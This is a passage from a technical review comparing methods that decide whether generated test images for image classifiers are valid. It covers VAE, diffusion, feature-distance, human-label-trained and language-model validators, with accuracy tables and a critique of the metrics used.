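The study used only one class per dataset, such as the digit 5 or pizza, to limit the resources the experiments needed, but results can differ considerably between classes. In the later benchmark, Maryam and colleagues used the same tools to generate ImageNet images of two classes. With small changes to the codes, assessors agreed that 89% of BigGAN's misclassified pizzas were valid, but only 74% of its misclassified teddy bears. Pizzas are also easy to generate convincingly, since an irregular arrangement of textures can still look like a pizza.

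The study used only images that a classifier had already mislabelled. This suits testers, who want to filter such images, but the results are weak evidence of how well a validator would screen inputs to a running system, where most inputs are ordinary and the classifier labels most of them correctly.

Riccio and Tonella tested a single VAE design on ImageNet and do not report how well it rebuilt ordinary photographs. A better network might reject some invalid images or rebuild them even more accurately. Their replication package includes SelfOracle's results at other thresholds, but a new threshold would not change how the VAE ranks the images.

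The human verdicts for ImageNet are also more lenient than the definition of validity. Assessors could not choose among all 1,000 of the classifier's labels, so an image of something outside the list could pass as "another real-world object". Someone looking at a celebrity's face would presumably choose that answer, although DAIV's threshold is based on faces as examples of what to reject. The six invalid images are those in which both assessors saw no object at all, so a stricter question would probably have found more.

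The small number of ImageNet images is the easiest limitation to fix. Maryam and colleagues judged 80 too few when they developed the validator DeepNaqqal, and extended the set to 480 in 2026.

### Human judges in later studies

Two of the 2023 study's findings led other researchers to stop relying on such validators. Maryam and colleagues excluded automated validators based on the training distribution from their benchmark of generative models because these validators check only whether an image resembles the training data and ignore whether it has kept its label.

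The benchmark used 364 human assessors, with two per image and an attention check in every survey. It compared VAEs, generative adversarial networks (which train an image-generating network against one that detects fakes) and diffusion models (which turn random noise into an image step by step).

People were much less satisfied with these images than with those of 2023. Of the misclassified MNIST digits made with larger changes to the codes, both assessors accepted 73 of 99 from the VAE, 67 of 96 from the adversarial network and 35 of 87 from the diffusion model. For house numbers, they accepted 26 of 66, 30 of 83 and 22 of 95. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2023 ones because they count disputed images as not valid. Counted that way, 67% of Sinvad's house numbers in 2023 were valid, instead of 90%.

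Images like these would make a better test of a validator. A validator that accepted all of the diffusion model's house numbers would be right about only a quarter of the time, so one that could recognise invalid images could be much more accurate. The researchers who made the images did not run DAIV or SelfOracle on them.

Human judgement also has limits. The 2025 study of power-line photographs, *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, discarded about 13% of its images because its two trained labellers disagreed, close to the 15% that Riccio and Tonella dropped. The labellers could recognise an unrealistic image but lacked the expertise to tell whether a cracked insulator in the original photograph was still cracked in the altered one, so experts at the company that supplied the photographs reviewed every image the labellers had passed.

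## Validators that use learned features, human labels or language models

Researchers have looked for validators that agree with human judgments more often than a VAE's pixel score does. Some reconstruct the image but use a different model or error measure. DeepSVDD measures distances between learned features. Only validators that learn from human judgments, or that ask a language model whether an image is valid, do without the assumption that valid means in-distribution.

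### Perceptual reconstruction error

A perceptual measure passes the original image and its reconstruction through a pretrained network and compares the resulting features instead of the pixels. A common one is Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which its designers calibrated to match human judgements of similarity. Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use it in ProtoDistVAE, a VAE that also learns a prototype, or typical latent code, for each class. It scores an image in four steps:

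1. The encoder turns the image into a code, and the program finds the nearest prototype.
2. The program divides the distance to that prototype by the sum of the distances to all prototypes.
3. The decoder rebuilds the image, and LPIPS measures the error.
4. The program rescales both numbers against nominal images and keeps the larger one as the score.

An image gets a good score only if its latent code lies near a prototype and the VAE reconstructs it well. The score therefore penalises unusual codes, which DAIV and SelfOracle don't take into account. The table compares the score's AUROC with that of a nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance between an image's features in an ordinary classifier and those of the closest training images. "Near" images resemble the nominal data more than "far" images do.

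| Nominal data | ProtoDistVAE, near | ProtoDistVAE, far | Nearest neighbour, near | Nearest neighbour, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.928 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.653 | 0.742 | 0.799 | 0.822 |
| ImageNet | 0.696 | 0.801 | 0.808 | 0.980 |

ProtoDistVAE outperforms competing methods on digits but not on any collection of photographs. Orglmeister and colleagues attribute the weaker results on photographs to their variety, their higher resolution, and the use of one latent space for both classification and detection. Code size also affects detection. With the distance score alone, a code 1/96 the size of the input gave an AUROC of 0.501, about chance, on both ImageNet tests, while a code 1/24 the size gave 0.673 and 0.786.

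When Orglmeister and colleagues trained ProtoDistVAE on pixel error, with CIFAR-10 as nominal data, it blurred both CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of clothing. Training it on LPIPS instead preserved more of the images' content and made the reconstructions of unfamiliar images differ more from the originals.

None of these tests used human judgments of generated images. The closest to a validity test used pictures from a camera on a commuter train. Software had picked out what it detected as trains and people, and annotators had set aside 5,001 pictures that showed neither. The best version separated these from those that did show trains or people with an AUROC of 0.888, but the pictures came from similar angles and varied little.

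### Reconstruction with diffusion models

Diffusion models learn to remove random noise from images. A detector can add noise to an image, have the model remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original. The model works directly from the noisy image, so the detail it can restore isn't limited by the size of a compressed code.

Unfamiliar images can still have lower errors than nominal ones. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show why with the best possible denoiser for the nominal data. At noise level $t$, the average error on unfamiliar images minus the average error on nominal ones is

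$$\Delta(t) = B(t) + \frac{\beta_t^4}{\alpha_t^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\big[\|\nabla\log p_t - \nabla\log q_t\|^2\big]$$

Here $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are the weights of the image and the noise in the mixture, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the distributions of noisy nominal and noisy unfamiliar images. The right-hand term measures how much the two distributions differ and is never negative. $B(t)$ compares how hard each kind of image is to denoise with a denoiser made for that kind. If the unfamiliar images are much simpler, $B(t)$ is negative and can outweigh the other term, in which case the detector ranks them as more normal than the nominal images.

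A one-pixel example shows another way this can happen. Suppose the pixel is −1 or 1 in nominal images and 0 in an unfamiliar image. Under heavy noise the denoiser can't distinguish −1 from 1, so it predicts roughly 0. Its squared error is about 1 for nominal images and about 0 for the unfamiliar one. Under light noise it predicts −1 or 1, so the error is about 0 for nominal images and about 1 for the unfamiliar one.

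Near 0, however, a small change to the noisy input moves the prediction sharply towards −1 or 1. Javid and colleagues' detector, DUO, uses this sensitivity. It slightly changes the noisy image in 32 random directions, measures how strongly one of the network's internal layers responds, and combines the result with the reconstruction error.

DUO's AUROC was 0.882 with ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels as nominal data and house numbers and textures as unfamiliar images. EigenScore, an earlier diffusion-based detector, reached 0.732. With CIFAR-10 as nominal data and SVHN as unfamiliar images, DUO reached 0.986, an older detector based on diffusion reconstruction alone reached 0.944, and Yoon and colleagues' VAE scored 0.191. These are large gains, but DUO's AUROC was only 0.657 with CIFAR-100 as nominal data and CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar images. The ImageNet test also used reduced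 images, and full-size ones have about twelve times as many pixel values.

DUO takes 0.28 seconds per image on one data-centre GPU, so checking 10,000 generated tests would take about 47 minutes. It also requires a diffusion model trained on the nominal data.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) also used ImageNet as nominal data. Its detector, DISC, compares the noisy and denoised images at several noise levels by pixel error, LPIPS, and statistics of texture and frequency. It includes the texture statistics because a learned measure can miss properties that its network ignores. DISC's average AUROC on ImageNet was 0.740, compared with 0.640 for a distance in a classifier's feature space and about 0.50 for the classifier's confidence.

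The unfamiliar images in that test included ImageNet-C (corrupted copies of ImageNet photographs) and ImageNet-A (photographs of familiar classes that classifiers tend to mislabel). People can label most of these images, so a validator for test images should accept them. A higher AUROC on this test can therefore mean that the validator wrongly rejects more images.

DISC can also help identify which collection an image came from, which may be more useful to a tester. A small network trained on labelled examples of DISC's measurements identified the collection 62% of the time, compared with 34% when it used the combined scores of ten other detectors. A developer could in principle use this to keep corrupted images that are still readable and reject the rest, but would need examples of each kind.

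### Distance in a feature space

DeepSVDD (deep support vector data description), which Ruff and colleagues published in 2018, does not rebuild the image. It trains a network to map nominal images to points that lie close together, draws a sphere around them, and rejects any image whose point falls outside. Apart from a penalty on large weights, training minimises

$$R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\ \|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2 - R^2\big)$$

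where $\phi(x_i)$ is the point for training image $x_i$, $c$ is the centre of the sphere, $R$ is its radius and $n$ is the number of images. The $R^2$ term shrinks the sphere, and the sum charges for points left outside. The constant $\nu$ limits the share of training images that may lie outside.

DeepSVDD needs neither good reconstruction nor an anomalous dataset, but it still classifies inputs as valid if they resemble the training data. Zhang and colleagues found it the best of the validators they compared, which did not include SelfOracle.

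Maryam and colleagues tested DeepSVDD in *DeepNaqqal*, their 2026 comparison of seven validators. For ImageNet, they trained it on features from ResNet-50, a pretrained classifier, because training the whole network on such data would take too much computation. DeepSVDD matched human verdicts on 68.4% of the ImageNet images, the lowest rate among the seven validators. Maryam and colleagues explain that photographs of one class vary so much that their features form several clusters, which DeepSVDD's single sphere fits badly.

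Suppose the features lie on a line and the nominal images form two clusters, one within 1 of −10 and the other within 1 of 10. A sphere centred on 0 needs a radius of 11 to hold them all. It accepts an image at 0 and gives it the best possible score, even though that image is far from both clusters. A sphere of radius 8 still accepts that image but rejects every nominal one. The nearest-neighbour detector avoids this problem because it has no single centre, but Maryam and colleagues did not test it.

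The 68.4% is hard to interpret for two other reasons. DeepSVDD's radius left up to 10% of the training images outside the sphere, so it probably rejects ordinary images far more often than SelfOracle, whose rate was 1 in 10,000. The paper also reports separate accuracies of 88.0%, 90.8%, 100% and 76.1% for the four ImageNet generators. Accuracy on a test set drawn from the same images should be about 90%, so the 68.4% may come from a different configuration or an error.

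### Training on human verdicts

DeepNaqqal treats validity as an ordinary classification task, with human verdicts as the labels. Maryam and colleagues train it as follows:

1. Two people judge each generated image, and the developer keeps the images on which they agree.
2. The program sets aside 30% of the images for testing and preserves the mix of generators and verdicts in both parts.
3. If a generator has fewer than 100 valid or 100 invalid training images, the program adds slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies. It keeps only copies that the classifier under test also mislabels.
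4. The program takes VGG16, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, replaces its final layers with new ones that output "valid" or "invalid", and trains only the new layers.

The digit images and their verdicts came from Riccio and Tonella. For ImageNet, Maryam and colleagues generated 480 images, 120 each with DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, and recruited 96 new assessors. Each assessor chose among eleven answers: the expected class, the classifier's eight most common wrong labels, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". Only the last answer marked an image as invalid.

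The table gives each validator's accuracy, averaged over seven runs. Maryam and colleagues do not report the baseline accuracy of accepting every image. For the digit datasets, it follows from the 2023 counts, and for ImageNet, it is estimated from DAIV's results. DAIV scored 1.000 on the ImageNet images from DLFuzz and Feature Perturbations, which were all valid, so it accepted all of them. If it also accepted everything from DeepXplore and Sinvad, as it did in 2023, its accuracy equals the share of valid images, which is the baseline.

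| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.960 | 0.809 | about 0.95 |
| DeepNaqqal | 0.980 | 0.859 | 0.961 |
| DAIV | 0.677 | 0.701 | 0.947 |
| SelfOracle | 0.834 | 0.759 | 0.939 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.684 |
| LLaVA | 0.667 | 0.610 | 0.867 |
| GPT-4o | 0.777 | 0.682 | 0.896 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.782 | 0.752 | 0.922 |

DeepNaqqal has the highest accuracy on every dataset and is the only validator that clearly beats the baseline on any of them. Its lead over the next best validator is nearly 15 percentage points on MNIST but only 1.4 on ImageNet. Most of the MNIST lead comes from the other validators rejecting readable digits, since a program that accepted every image would beat all of them on MNIST. DeepNaqqal beats that program by two points on MNIST, five on SVHN and about one on ImageNet, which is roughly two images in a test set of 130.

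The size of the network affects the validator's accuracy. When Maryam and colleagues built the SVHN validator on a smaller network that was not pretrained on ImageNet, its accuracy was 0.769, below the baseline.

### Generators that the validator has not seen

Maryam and colleagues also trained DeepNaqqal on images from a single generator and tested it on other images from the same generator. In a separate experiment, they trained it on images from every generator except one and tested it on images from the one left out. The table compares the two experiments for six cases.

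| Test images | Accept everything | Trained on the same generator | Trained on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, MNIST | 0.806 | 0.980 | 0.843 |
| DeepXplore, SVHN | 0.765 | 0.908 | 0.868 |
| DeepJanus, SVHN | 0.605 | 0.944 | 0.737 |
| DLFuzz, SVHN | 0.959 | 0.929 | 0.849 |
| Sinvad, SVHN | 0.905 | 0.919 | 0.826 |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | about 0.773 | 0.863 | 0.773 |

DeepNaqqal's result on DeepJanus images is the best evidence that a validator can learn what people mean by validity. After training on similar images, DeepNaqqal matched the human verdict on 94% of DeepJanus's house numbers, whereas DAIV and SelfOracle rejected almost all of them, readable or not. However, the test sets are small, with about 23 images for DeepJanus.

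DeepNaqqal loses much of its gain on unseen generators. Averaged over the generators left out, it scores 0.960 on MNIST, 0.819 on SVHN and 0.929 on ImageNet, while a program that accepts every image would score 0.959, 0.810 and about 0.939. On average it does no better than that program, although Maryam and colleagues conclude that it generalises well to unseen generators.

The Sinvad images for ImageNet show how accuracy can hide a validator's failure to reject invalid images. DeepNaqqal, DAIV and LLaVA all score 0.773 on them, and SelfOracle and DeepSVDD score 0.761. These scores are consistent with 68 and 67 correct verdicts on 88 images. The most likely explanation, which Maryam and colleagues do not discuss, is that 68 of the 88 images were valid and that these validators accepted all or nearly all 88.

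DeepNaqqal had almost no chance to learn what invalid ImageNet images look like. With Sinvad left out, every invalid ImageNet image in its training set came from DeepXplore, and DAIV's accuracy suggests that there were only about two. Cropped and rotated copies raised the number to 100 without adding new kinds of invalid image. The tie at 0.773 is weaker evidence about LLaVA, which rejected 23% of DLFuzz's ImageNet images although all of them were valid. LLaVA may have reached that score through a different mixture of errors.

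### The figures that accuracy leaves out

Two numbers would settle the matter: the share of valid images that a validator accepts and the share of invalid images that it rejects. Their average is the balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{valid images accepted}}{\text{valid images}} + \frac{\text{invalid images rejected}}{\text{invalid images}}\right)$$

A validator that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, however few invalid images there are. When most images are valid, validators with the same ordinary accuracy can have very different balanced accuracies. If 94.7% of the ImageNet test images are valid, an accuracy of 0.961 could mean that DeepNaqqal rejected 26% of the invalid images and no valid ones. Its balanced accuracy would then be 0.63, and it would be of little use to a tester. It could also have rejected every invalid image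 and 4% of the valid ones, for an excellent balanced accuracy of 0.98.

Maryam and colleagues report only accuracy. Running the validators on the labelled images in their replication package would give both shares for each generator.

*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) compares an automatic filter with the judgments of seven people on whether 699 generated images showed the intended object. The filter agreed with them on 521 images, wrongly rejected 99 and wrongly accepted 79. These counts don't show whether the filter is more accurate than accepting every image, which is true only if more than 99 of the 521 agreements were rejections.

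### Labels and pretraining

DeepNaqqal's main burden is labelling, since the ImageNet set alone took 960 verdicts. When Maryam and colleagues cut the training set to a tenth, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 0.965 to 0.937, which is no better than accepting everything. They argue from this 2.8-point drop that far fewer labels would be enough, but a tenth of the training set is about 31 images, of which one or two would be invalid. On SVHN, where invalid images are more common, the validator trained on a tenth of the data scored about 0.826, slightly better than accepting everything.

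DeepNaqqal's features come from VGG16, which was also the ImageNet classifier under test, so a distortion that corrupts these features may cause errors in both the classifier and the validator. Using a different pretrained network for the validator would test this.

### Comparing a generated image with its original

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* calls its method HiL-TV. It reports an average accuracy of 97%, but it answers a different question. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, a valid image is an acceptable alteration of a particular original, so the validator always needs that original. The thirteen measures compare the two images, and people and a simple classifier then share the work:

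1. People label a portion of the pairs as valid or invalid.
2. The program trains a classifier, usually a random forest, on the thirteen measures.
3. The classifier labels every remaining pair for which its confidence exceeds a set level, such as 95%.
4. People label a small batch of the pairs that are left. The program retrains the classifier on all the labels so far and repeats from the third step until none remain.

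This addresses the premise about thresholds because the classifier learns from the kind of images it will classify. Retraining also uses the classifier's own confident labels, so it can reinforce early mistakes.

The 97% is more impressive than DeepNaqqal's 96% because accepting every pair would have been right for only 54.2% of the 6,493 pairs of power-line photographs and 80.7% of the 1,574 pairs from CIFAR-10. But the 97% is an average over tests in which people labelled 25%, 50% or 75% of the pairs. In a separate search for the settings that needed the least labelling, people had to label 19.5% of the power-line pairs, or about 1,270, and 48.8% of the CIFAR-10 pairs to reach 96% accuracy. That accuracy includes the pairs that people labelled, which are correct by definition, so the classifier was right on about 95% of the remaining power-line pairs.

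The CIFAR-10 labels also use a loose definition of "valid". People saw each picture for at most 200 milliseconds and said whether it showed a car. A pair counted as valid if the answer was the same for both images. A photograph of a cat that a transformation had made unrecognisable could therefore count as valid, because it would still not look like a car.

The VAE's training loss, one of HiL-TV's measures, had a correlation of 0.02 with the human labels on the power-line photographs and −0.09 on CIFAR-10. The similarity of deep features from a pretrained network had a correlation of 0.78 on the power-line photographs but 0.01 on CIFAR-10's tiny images, so learned features don't work on every dataset either. The study used one VAE design for both datasets and suggests that a design tuned to each might have done better.

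### Asking a language model

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text, so a tester can describe validity in words and ask whether an image qualifies. VAE-based validators depend on matching a distribution, reconstructing the image and setting a threshold, and this method does none of these. Maryam and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and the open model LLaVA a definition of validity for each dataset and asked for a yes or no answer. Adding labelled examples to the prompt made the results worse, because the models repeated the example labels whatever the image showed.

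GPT-5.1 reached 0.922 on ImageNet, below the baseline. Its errors on digits are clearer, because some generators produced only valid digits, so any rejection of those is wrong. GPT-5.1 rejected 73 of DLFuzz's 99 valid digits and GPT-4o rejected 53, although people can hardly see the noise DLFuzz adds. LLaVA rejected only four of DLFuzz's digits but more than half of Sinvad's, all of which were valid. Maryam and colleagues suggest that digit images are rare in the models' training data. The prompt may also matter, since a model could take "a valid handwritten digit" to mean a clean one.

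The language models did do better than the VAEs on some images. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on every ImageNet image from DeepXplore. On DeepXplore's digits, GPT-5.1 scored 0.849 without any training examples, while DAIV scored 0.108 and SelfOracle 0.161. That is above the baseline of 0.806 and level with DeepNaqqal when it was trained without DeepXplore's images. On ImageNet images from Sinvad, however, GPT-5.1 scored 0.705 and GPT-4o only 0.477, both below the 0.773 for accepting every image.

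Results from related tasks suggest that performance depends heavily on which model is used and how it is questioned. In *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), four open models judged 2,400 outputs of image generators, and their agreement with expert labels (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.47 for a relative of LLaVA to 0.81 for Qwen3-VL-8B. LLaVA's poor results are therefore weak evidence against open models in general. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, included 117 questions that needed visual evidence. On these, a model matched the human answer 68.4% of the time when asked directly and 91.5% when a procedure grounded its answer in evidence from the image. Maryam and colleagues asked for a direct verdict, so their figures may understate what the same models could do. Stronger models have also appeared since GPT-5.1.

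Unusual images remain difficult for these models too. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy was 87% on in-distribution images and 59% on the hardest out-of-distribution ones, where guessing would score about 50%. Most images given to a validator for generated tests are unusual. The owners of closed models can also change them, so a tester who repeats the filtering a year later may get a different set of tests.
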